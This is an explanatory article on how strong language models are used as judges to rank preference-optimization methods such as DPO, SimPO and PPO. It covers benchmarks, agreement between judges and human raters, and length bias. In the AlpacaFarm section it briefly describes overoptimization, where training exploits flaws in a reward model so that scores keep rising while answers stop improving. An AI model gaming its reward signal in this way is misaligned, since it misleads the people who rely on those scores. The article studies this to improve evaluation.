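# Using Strong Language Models to Judge Which Alignment Training Method Works Best

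## How does a language model judge a training method?

In pre-training, a large language model learns to continue passages from a huge collection of documents, but the resulting model makes a poor assistant. Post-training covers all later changes to the model, which aim to make it useful and safe. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) divides post-training into the two stages it usually involves. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better.

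Researchers have proposed many methods for the second stage since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and each new method needs evidence that it beats the old ones. Many researchers get that evidence from another language model. They train models with the competing methods, collect the models' answers to a fixed list of prompts, and ask a strong model such as GPT-4, called the judge, which answers are better. They then present the judge's verdicts as a ranking of training methods, and often as progress in alignment, which means that a model behaves as people want it to, helpfully, honestly and without causing harm.

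### The methods under comparison

The older method of preference optimization uses a reward model. People compare pairs of answers from the SFT model, and researchers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on.

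Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. For each pair it computes the loss below, and training lowers the average over all pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

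Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model being trained gives an answer $y$ probability $p(y\mid x)$, and a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model, gives it probability $p_0(y\mid x)$. Each logarithm measures how far training has moved the model towards an answer or away from it. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns $\beta$ times the difference between the two logarithms into the modelled probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$.

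Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model orders wrongly change its parameters more than pairs it orders correctly.

Later methods change parts of this recipe. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and requires the preferred answer to outscore the rejected one by a set margin. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) combines preference optimization with SFT by adding a term to the imitation loss that favours the preferred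 answer over the rejected one. It also has no reference model.

### One comparison, step by step

Meng and colleagues followed the usual steps in an experiment with Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the base model on a public set of example dialogues to produce an SFT model. They then trained nine copies of the SFT model on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, using a different method for each copy, including DPO and SimPO. The SFT model and the nine copies each answered the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. For each prompt, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compared the model's answer with one from a fixed baseline and gave its preference. A model's win rate is the average of these preferences. After a statistical adjustment for answer length, the win rate was 8.4% for the SFT model, 15.1% for the DPO model and 21.5% for the SimPO model.

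The judge compared answers from DPO and SimPO with the baseline's answers rather than with each other, and the methods are ranked by how well each did against the baseline. Both models lost most of their comparisons, as one would expect of small models facing GPT-4 Turbo, and the paper's case for SimPO rests on the 6.4-point gap between them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, instead had a judge compare answers from two differently trained models directly on three of their four test sets.

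In its simplest form the win rate is

$$\text{win rate} = 100\times\frac{\text{wins}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{number of prompts}}$$

Suppose a model answers ten prompts, and the judge prefers its answer four times, prefers the baseline's five times and calls one tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 100 × (4 + 0.5) / 10, or 45%. A paper that counted only outright wins would report 40% from the same verdicts, so win rates are comparable only if they treat ties the same way.

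AlpacaEval 2 has a finer scale. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines its win rate as the average probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model, so a preference of 0.7 adds 0.7 of a win. On either scale, a baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a rate of 30% into 70%.

### Three benchmarks

Most papers on preference optimization use some combination of three benchmarks. The table gives their standard settings and the cost of judging one model at 2024 prices.

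| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80 questions, each with a follow-up | 805 instructions | 500 technical, mostly problem-solving requests |
| Baseline | none | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 |
| Judge | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Scoring | grade from 1 to 10 | average preference, raw and length-controlled | five-point preference, both answer orders |
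| Cost per model | $10 | $10 | $20 |

MT-Bench is the oldest of them. It has ten handwritten questions in each of eight categories, among them writing, reasoning, math and coding. Each question has two turns, and the second tests whether a model can follow a conversation. For example, after asking for a travel post about Hawaii, the user asks for a rewrite in which every sentence begins with the letter A. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two main ways to judge the answers. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. In single-answer grading, the judge scores each answer alone, which takes fewer judgments when there are many models but can miss small differences. Papers on training methods normally report these grades, which tend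 to be close together. In the Mistral-7B experiment above, GPT-4 Turbo gave DPO 5.9 and SimPO 6.0.

The prompts in AlpacaEval 2 come from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a framework for cheap experiments on learning from feedback. AlpacaFarm combthe prompts of five public test sets so that the mixture resembled what people had typed into the demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. The first version of AlpacaEval used an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, as its baseline. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge.

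Arena-Hard draws on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) grouped 200,000 user prompts from the site into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo rated each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. The researchers discarded low-scoring prompts and sampled two prompts from each of 250 topics. To compare two answers, the judge first writes its own solution, then rates its preference on a five-point scale, from strongly favoring one answer to strongly favoring the other. It judges each prompt twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. The researchers rank the models with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for turning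 pairwise results into scores, and resample the judgments to calculate a confidence interval.

### Why researchers use judges

These benchmarks filled a gap in existing evaluations. Zheng and colleagues observed that users strongly preferred chat models to the base models they were built from, yet the two scored almost the same on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. Open-ended requests have no answer key, and older metrics that count the words shared with a reference text are a poor measure of a travel post's quality. Human raters can judge that quality, but they are slow and costly.

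In 2023 Dubois and colleagues reported that 1,000 comparisons simulated with language models in AlpacaFarm cost $6, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost, and that the simulation ranked methods much as human feedback did. Those prices are out of date, but they explain why the practice became common. Meng and colleagues reported results for 40 models: nine training methods and an untouched SFT model in each of four settings. At the prices in the table above, evaluating all 40 once on all three benchmarks would cost about $1,600. Few academic groups could have paid people to do the same work every time they changed a method.

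Researchers were still using this practice in 2026, some with newer judges. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared their method with DPO, SimPO, KTO, ORPO and others on the same three benchmarks. Citing cost, they replaced the original judges with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1, and repeated one of their tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether a second judge agreed. In *SP2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the official AlpacaEval 2 procedure with its default judge.

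### From a verdict to a claim about alignment

The judge produces a preference between two pieces of text. Concluding from this that one training method aligns models better than another takes four inferences: the preferred answer is better, the model that writes such answers is better, the method used to train that model is better, and the method is better at aligning models. Any of these can fail even if the ones before it hold.

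Judges sometimes misjudge individual answers. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten math questions, in both orders, and in 14 of 20 judgments it accepted an incorrect answer as correct. When the prompt included a reference solution, the number fell to 3. In one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but made a mistake after seeing the wrong answers. Newer models are far better at mathematics, so this failure should be rarer now. In the same experiments, the order of the answers and padding could also sway the verdict, and these influences have less to do with skill.

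Even if every verdict is right, a win rate describes a model only on one kind of prompt and against one opponent. When Meng and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, SimPO beat a method called CPO on AlpacaEval 2, by 32.1% to 23.8% after adjustment for length, but CPO was ahead on Arena-Hard, by 22.6% to 21.0%. Comparing models through a common baseline also assumes that a model which does better against GPT-4 Turbo would win a direct match. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *LLMs-as-Judges*, that language models' preferences are not always transitive, so a judge may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

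The gap in win rate between two training methods can also depend on how randomly the models choose their words when answering, a setting that is not part of either method. In an early comparison on summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues measured win rates of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO when each model always chose its most probable next word. With more randomness, PPO's win rate could drop to that of the model before any preference training, while DPO's fell much less.

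The third inference, from a trained model to a training method, is probably the one researchers treat least carefully. A trained model is the product of its data, its tuning and some luck as well as the algorithm. In the best-known SimPO result, a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 rose from 51.1% to 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 after training. But Meng and colleagues had also used a stronger reward model to choose the preference pairs, and they found that this change improved results considerably on its own. They also warn that tuning is crucial for every method they tested, including DPO. A new method can therefore easily beat an old one if its inventors tune only the new one carefully.

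Even a carefully tuned comparison can fail to show which method is better. He et al. compared a variant of DPO that gives each preference pair its own $\beta$ with ordinary DPO using the best of three $\beta$ values. The variant scored higher on two of four starting models, by 0.10 and 1.07 points, and lower on the other two. For each starting model, they reported the variant's configuration with the highest benchmark score, chosen from more options than DPO had. The configuration they recommend as a default scored slightly below tuned DPO on all three models for which they report it. These results support their conclusion that the variant is competitive, but hardly show that it is better. Ethayarajh et al. went further and concluded from their work on KTO that no single loss function is best in every setting.

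Alignment covers more than these benchmarks measure. Feuer et al. found papers that rely solely or mainly on judge benchmarks yet claim in their abstracts to reduce harm or improve reasoning. The benchmarks' prompts give such claims little support. AlpacaEval took 129 of its 805 prompts from a test set that Anthropic built for helpfulness, and none from a set built for harmlessness. Arena-Hard favors technically difficult prompts and leaves out offensive content. A method that made models more willing to help with dangerous requests might therefore lose few or no points on either benchmark. He et al. acknowledge this limitation in their own results, noting that AlpacaEval 2 does not capture rare or adversarial failures well, and they do not claim to have measured safety.

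## Do judges rank training methods as people do?

The most direct way to find out is to rank the same methods twice, once with people and once with language models in their place, and compare the rankings. This is expensive because people have to provide the training labels as well as the final judgments, but Dubois and colleagues did it in 2023 to test their AlpacaFarm framework.

### AlpacaFarm's two rankings

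The researchers began with LLaMA 7B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 example answers. This SFT model then wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 further instructions. Crowdworkers marked the better answer in each pair, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators did the same. Each simulated annotator was a different prompt given to GPT-4, ChatGPT or Davinci003. For the training labels, the researchers reversed a quarter of the pool's choices at random to imitate human inconsistency.

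The researchers then tested the methods in two parallel experiments. In the simulated one, they used each method to train a model on the pool's labels, and the pool, now without the random reversals, compared the model's answers with those of Davinci003. In the human one, they trained on the crowdworkers' labels, and crowdworkers made the comparisons. Both groups also judged four models that the researchers had not trained. The table lists the ten models that both groups scored.

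| Model | Trained in the study | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | no | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | yes | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | yes | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | yes | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT, 52,000 examples | yes | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | yes | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | yes | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | no | 24.4% | 32.5% |
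| LLaMA 7B | no | 11.3% | 6.5% |

Best-of-1024 draws 1,024 answers from the SFT model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest, without further training the language model. Expert iteration fine-tunes the SFT model on answers selected this way. Binary FeedME continues supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer from each pair.

The two orders have a rank correlation of 0.98. The measure is Spearman's coefficient,

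$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here two pairs of neighbours trade places, so the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho$ is 0.98. Without the four models that the researchers had not trained, six models and one swap remain, and the correlation is 0.94.

In one mismatch, crowdworkers preferred the SFT model trained on 10,000 examples, while the simulated annotators preferred the one trained on 52,000. In the other, people put PPO ahead of ChatGPT by about two points, while the simulated annotators put ChatGPT ahead by almost 15. Dubois and colleagues had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and they think this lost it votes, since both groups liked longer answers. They regard neither mismatch as a major mistake, partly because they would not expect a seven-billion-parameter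 model to beat ChatGPT by much. That view is reasonable, but it favors the simulated rankings over the human ones they were meant to reproduce.

The evidence on training methods is thinner than a correlation of 0.98 suggests. Of the six models the researchers trained and scored both ways, two had no preference optimization. The other four used preference data in different ways, and both experiments ranked them in the same order. Four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck, but PPO's simulated lead over best-of-1024 was only 1.8 points, about as large as the uncertainty given for each figure. DPO, which tied with PPO in simulation at 46.8%, had no human score. Neither did two weaker methods that the researchers dropped after poor results in development. All the trained models started from LLaMA 7B and answered fairly simple, single-turn instructions. AlpacaFarm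 therefore offers no direct evidence that a judge can rank DPO and its many successors, which is how papers on preference optimization now use judges.

The two experiments also produced different models, so the correlation does not show that people and simulated annotators liked the same ones. When crowdworkers judged the best PPO model from the simulated experiment, its win rate was 43%, against 44% for the SFT model it started from. The simulated annotators had put PPO ten points above SFT. The simulation was therefore useful for choosing a good method, but people did not see the improvement it had shown in its own model. The researchers recommend using the standard simulation to choose a method, then training again with that method on human feedback.

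### How good agreement hid overoptimization

On individual pairs, the simulated pool chose the same answer as the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and another crowdworker did so 66% of the time. Single GPT-4 prompts did at least as well as the pool, and one reached 68%. This makes the pool look unnecessary, and the researchers tested whether one GPT-4 prompt could replace it.

The replacement changed the conclusions. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as PPO trained for longer or best-of-n sampling chose from more answers. This is overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. When the single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the labels and the verdicts, the decline disappeared. Best-of-1024 also beat PPO by a wide margin, whereas people preferred PPO. Anyone relying on that experiment would have chosen the wrong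 method and optimized it too far.

Dubois and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was too consistent. They found that a single label disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source 35% of the time for crowdworkers and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. Noisy labels produce a flawed reward model, and further optimization exploits the flaws. GPT-4's more consistent labels are easier to learn, so there is less to exploit. In follow-up experiments, the random reversals accounted for most of the effect, and the 13 annotators without them did not reproduce the decline. The researchers chose a 25% reversal rate because it was the lowest they tried that reproduced it, so the simulation resembles human feedback on this point partly because they tuned it to do so.

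The distortion began with the training labels, so it matters most for papers in which a language model both labels the training data and judges the result. It occurred even though the GPT-4 prompt often agreed with people on individual answers, so such agreement is not enough to validate a judge for comparing methods.

### Two human studies from 2023

The paper that introduced DPO used GPT-4 to compare summaries of Reddit posts, and included a small human study to justify this. Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical fields, each compared 25 pairs of summaries. Each pair had one summary from PPO at its best setting and one from DPO, the SFT model, or PPO with much more randomness. GPT-4 judged the same match-ups with two prompts: a simple one that asked which summary better captured the important points, and another that also asked which was more concise.

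| Against PPO at its best setting | DPO | SFT | PPO, more random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement with people, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement with people, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between people | 65% | not measured | 87% |

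The paper justified using GPT-4 as a judge by showing that it agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. But in the most important comparison, DPO against PPO, the simple prompt agreed with people more often than the concise prompt did (70% to 67%) and still ranked PPO first, while people preferred DPO. Its errors were systematic, because with this prompt GPT-4 chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did. The paper used the concise prompt for its main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones. With only 150 pairs of DPO and PPO summaries, DPO's 47% win rate under the simple prompt is hard to distinguish from a tie, so the reversal may be partly due to chance, but a reader who saw only the agreement figures would still have chosen the worse prompt.

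The best-known agreement figure comes from Zheng and colleagues, who collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with these people 85% of the time, while they agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and cases in which GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers were swapped. With those included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people, where random choice would give 33%. For the first turn of the conversations, the 85% figure is based on 859 of 1,343 votes.

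The models in that study also varied widely in ability, from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant. Agreement was nearly 100% for the most lopsided pairs of models and about 70% for the most evenly matched. Two models trained from the same starting point with rival methods are more like the evenly matched pairs, so the 70% figure is more relevant to comparing methods.

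### From agreement to ranking

A judge that is often wrong about individual answers can still put methods in the right order, because a win rate averages hundreds of verdicts. Suppose a model's answer really is better than the baseline's on a share $p$ of prompts, and the judge picks the better answer with probability $a$, whichever model wrote it. The judge reports a win when it correctly recognizes a better answer or mistakenly prefers a worse one:

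$$\text{reported win rate} = ap+(1-a)(1-p) = (1-a)+(2a-1)p$$

With $a = 0.65$, true win rates of 60% and 50% appear as 53% and 50%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from ten points to three. As long as $a$ is above one half and the same for every model, a researcher can find the true order by using enough prompts. But detecting a gap that is 0.3 times its true size takes about 11 times as many prompts as with a perfect judge.

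The argument fails if the judge's errors favour one method. If the model with the true win rate of 50% gives answers with some feature that the judge favours regardless of quality, the judge might pick 75% of the model's better answers and 45% of its worse ones. The judge would still be right 65% of the time, but it would give this model a win rate of 60%, well above the 53% it gives the better model. Adding prompts would only make the wrong result look more certain. This is probably what happened with the simple prompt in the DPO study. Statistical corrections for such unequal errors need some human labels.

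The order can also change without any favouritism if the judge is less accurate on one model's answers. For example, if model A has a true win rate of 60% and the judge is right about its answers 55% of the time, its reported win rate is 51%. If model B has a true win rate of 55% and the judge is right 80% of the time, its reported win rate is 53%, which puts it ahead of A. Neither problem can be seen in an agreement figure averaged over many models.

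### Accuracy and rank correlation in practice

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides data on both measures. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users on answers from 20 leading models. The researchers checked how often judges and reward models chose the same answer as the voter, excluding ties. They also ranked the 20 models by each judge's verdicts and compared that ranking with the human one.

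GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard prompt matched 67.7% of votes, and its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.96. Most of the other strong judges had similar results, as the averaging argument predicts. But judges that matched more votes did not always rank the models better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the AlpacaEval prompt matched 65.3% of votes but had a rank correlation of only 0.85, while an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 62.6% and had a correlation of 0.94. Presumably Claude's errors were less evenly spread over the 20 models.

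Frick and colleagues then tested which of these measures predicts how well a reward model works in training. They used nine reward models to label answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained one copy of the model with DPO on each set of labels. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models. A reward model's accuracy on individual votes best predicted how well people liked the resulting model, while its rank correlation had almost no predictive value. The researchers suggest that accuracy is more informative because it measures individual preferences, which are what DPO learns from. A scorer that can rank 20 well-known models is therefore not necessarily a good source of training labels, although the sample of nine strong reward models is small and the result covers only one base model and one training method.

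The experiment also shows roughly how strongly people prefer one closely related model over another. The nine copies differed only in the labels they learned from, and their Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216. On the usual Arena scale, that gap means the best copy would win about 56% of votes against the worst. A judge with 65% accuracy that was equally likely to err whichever copy people preferred would put that win rate at 52%.

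A high rank correlation is easier to achieve than it sounds. If 20 models formed ten pairs of near equals, with large gaps between the pairs, a judge could get the order wrong within every pair and still have a correlation of 0.98 with the true ranking, because it would be right about any two models from different pairs. But comparing training methods is more like comparing the two models within a pair.

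Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) give another reason for caution in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*. They had GPT-4o rank 15 models by the quality of their answers, then ranked the same models by how well their own judgments agreed with GPT-4o's. The two rankings correlated at 0.97 on the Arena-Hard prompts and 0.84 on the AlpacaEval prompts. These figures exclude every comparison in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which was 51% of comparisons on Arena-Hard and 58% on AlpacaEval. Without this exclusion, the correlations were much lower.

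The finding led to a benchmark, AlignEval, which scores a model on how well it judges answers, without evaluating the answers it writes. Combined with IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, AlignEval ranked 23 models with a correlation of 0.94 to Chatbot Arena's human ranking, at least as high as the usual judge benchmarks. The paper presents this as a cheaper way to evaluate models, and it may be one. But if a benchmark can reproduce the human ranking so well without anyone judging the models' open-ended answers, then reproducing that ranking is weak evidence that a judge can tell good answers from slightly better ones. Both rankings may largely reflect the models' general capability. Two copies of one model trained with DPO and SimPO have much the same general capability, so measuring it would do little to help rank them.

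### Similar models and newer judges

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that judge-based rankings generally matched those of Chatbot Arena well, but the match deteriorated quickly when the models were close in performance. The paper gives versions of one pre-trained model fine-tuned in different ways as a typical case where this matters. Judges that were more accurate on individual answers also did not always rank models more accurately, so a researcher cannot safely choose a judge by its accuracy on individual answers alone.

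More recent models show a similar pattern. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), language models judged pairs of models, including GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro against the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. The judges agreed with one another 78% of the time on average. They agreed least about Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B, two sizes of the same model. The experiment did not measure whether the judges agreed with people, but when judges disagree, at least some of them must be wrong.

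*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) summarizes work on ranking texts by Brocai and Becker (2026), who also found that disagreements concentrate on pairs with small differences in quality. They point out that this limits the damage to the overall ranking. That is reassuring for a leaderboard of very different models, but less so for a paper claiming that a new method beats DPO by a few points, since its main claim concerns such a pair.

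Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a small exception in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*. They used DPO to train a model for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. A trained practitioner ranked pairs of the model's replies without seeing the judge's scores. The practitioner agreed strongly with the judge, about as often when the scores were close as when they were far apart. The judge had detailed instructions on what good counselling looks like, so the result suggests that close comparisons are less of a problem when the criteria are specific. However, it comes from one expert in a narrow field, and the scores compared single replies rather than whole models.

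Measuring how much judges have improved since 2023 is harder, because studies use different tasks and count agreement differently. In *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, Wei, He and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo with judge prompts from published alignment papers. They counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the human-preferred answer in both presentation orders. The best combination of model and prompt for each task was correct on 67% of Reddit summaries and 62% of helpfulness dialogues, and several combinations scored below 20%. With one order picked at random, the same two best combinations scored 74% and 69%.

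In two 2026 studies, how often judges agreed with people depended heavily on the question they had to answer. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a judge decided whether a model's response violated one specific rule. The judge agreed with the people in 87% of 180 comparisons, about as often as the people agreed with each other. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people and a judge compared pairs of answers to say which was better. People called 39 of 96 pairs equally good and agreed with the judge on 41 of the other 57, or 72%, with a margin of error from 59% to 82%.

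*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five LLM judges, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, with three people who rated the same answers to questions about culture. On how well an answer did its task, the correlation between judges and people was 0.42, or 88% of the correlation among the people themselves. That share fell to 58% and 66% on two criteria that were more subjective. General requests to pick the "better" answer mix both kinds of criteria, and a benchmark score does not show how much each kind contributed.

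Newer or larger judges are not necessarily closer to people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with human graders. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, had the highest correlation with human scores at 0.88, slightly ahead of GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. Correlation shows only that a judge's scores rise and fall with people's, so the study added a second test based on how often a judge gave the same grade as people, after allowing for chance. Of the 36 judges with a correlation of at least 0.80, 27 reached the top tier on this test.

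These newer studies show that current judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, at least on well-defined questions. None of them repeats AlpacaFarm's experiment, which trained models with several methods on human feedback, had people rank the results and compared that ranking with a judge's. They therefore don't show whether a current judge would rank DPO, SimPO and KTO in the same order as human raters would.

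### Are human raters the right standard?

All of this evidence treats human choices as the correct answer, yet people often disagree. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 participants chose the better of two arguments, and any two of them agreed only 56% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time. A majority vote is more stable than any one person's choice and therefore easier to match, so the higher figure doesn't show that the judge was better than the people. The same problem arose in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, where judges appeared to beat the human level when the researchers compared them with the average of three raters, but not when the researchers measured judges and people in the same way.

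Disagreement among people also limits how often a judge can agree with them. Suppose every pair has one better answer and two people are equally likely to pick it, each choosing independently. If they agree 65% of the time, as the volunteers did on DPO and PPO summaries, each is right about 77% of the time. A flawless judge would then match a given volunteer only 77% of the time, so GPT-4's 67% to 70% was closer to the best possible score than it looks. This reasoning fails if people have different tastes, because then no answer is better for everyone.

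Noise of this kind may explain part of a result that *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites from earlier work. When twelve judges all chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Either single votes are a very noisy record of quality, or the judges share preferences that people do not have. The paper's own experiments suggest that shared preferences play some role, since different judges tended to disagree with the human vote on the same comparisons, and a majority of five judges did no better than the best one alone. But an ambiguous pair or a careless vote would also make several judges disagree with the human vote at once, so these figures cannot separate the two causes.

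People also have preferences that have little to do with quality. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. They chose answers with lists 69% and 63% of the time, respectively. Dubois and colleagues took the similarity as a sign that their simulation was realistic. But preference training also made the answers much longer, and picking the best of 16 raised the average from 278 to 570 characters. If people and judges both reward length, agreement and rank correlation can be high even when neither group has found the method that gives the most useful answers. Wei and colleagues found that all their judges favoured long answers even more than human raters did, so judges may exaggerate this human preference.

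The human standard also depends on which people are chosen. Dubois and colleagues selected 16 crowdworkers from 34 candidates because they agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. They later removed one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That person may well have been guessing, but removing them meant that GPT-4 helped define the human standard used to assess the simulation. In the MT-Bench study, people who had disagreed with GPT-4 were then shown its verdict. They found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some had probably missed something, and others may have given in to a confident explanation.

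The right standard depends on what a paper claims. Human votes are the right test of whether people prefer a new method's answers, provided the voters resemble the people who will use the model. If a paper claims the answers are more accurate, votes are only a rough guide, and a test with known correct answers is better where one exists. Frick and colleagues note that correctness and human preference do not necessarily align, even though Chatbot Arena users are free to vote for whichever answer is right. One likely reason is that voters favor long or well-formatted answers.

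## How much does the length of answers sway the verdict?

A judge's preference for long answers matters more when comparing training methods than when comparing single answers. If one method makes a model write longer answers, the preference helps that model on most prompts, so the judge's mistakes do not cancel out. Preference optimization often changes answer length, as it did in AlpacaFarm, and some methods change it more than others.

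### Training methods change how long answers are

TÜLU 2 is a family of open chat models released both with and without DPO training. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) compared the two versions on the AlpacaEval prompts. DPO lengthened the average answer from 204 to 283 words in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 184 to 267 words in the 70-billion-parameter model. The raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo more than doubled at every size.

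To find out how much of this gain came from length, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write baseline answers in five length bands, from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words. They compared each TÜLU answer with a baseline answer of similar length. DPO still helped at every model size, but its advantage over SFT fell from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the smallest model and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the largest. Length seems to explain less than half of DPO's gain here.

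The training data probably cause some of the lengthening. In 14 public preference datasets that Hu and colleagues examined, the preferred answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. Ten common reward models also gave higher average scores to detailed answers than to concise ones. SimPO uses per-token scoring partly to avoid rewarding length, but it does not always produce shorter answers than DPO.

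*AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and SimPO with its own method, also called AlphaPO, which changes how SimPO's score rises with an answer's probability. The table shows three of the paper's four settings.

| Starting model | Method | Average length, characters | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 2,034 | 22.2% | 22.0% | 14.8% |
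| | SimPO | 2,330 | 31.1% | 29.7% | 21.5% |
| | AlphaPO | 2,097 | 34.1% | 33.0% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 1,885 | 36.8% | 39.2% | 34.1% |
| | SimPO | 1,759 | 36.9% | 42.1% | 32.8% |
| | AlphaPO | 1,820 | 41.0% | 45.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | DPO | 2,042 | 65.8% | 67.8% | 60.7% |
| | SimPO | 1,832 | 67.4% | 73.7% | 59.0% |
| | AlphaPO | 1,802 | 65.9% | 74.1% | 57.7% |

On Mistral-7B, SimPO produced longer answers than DPO and clearly beat it with or without the correction for length. On Llama 3, the two had almost the same raw win rate, and SimPO led by 2.9 points only after the correction. On Gemma 2, SimPO had the highest raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and AlphaPO had the highest corrected one, while DPO came first on Arena-Hard.

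Gupta and colleagues attribute AlphaPO's weaker raw results on Gemma 2 to the judge's preference for long answers, since their Arena-Hard results had no length correction. The ranking does follow average answer length, which was 729 for DPO, 720 for SimPO and 689 for AlphaPO. But a length difference of about 1% is unlikely to explain DPO's lead over SimPO, and the 95% confidence intervals of all three win rates overlap, so chance is at least as good an explanation for the ranking.

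### How strongly do judges favor length and formatting?

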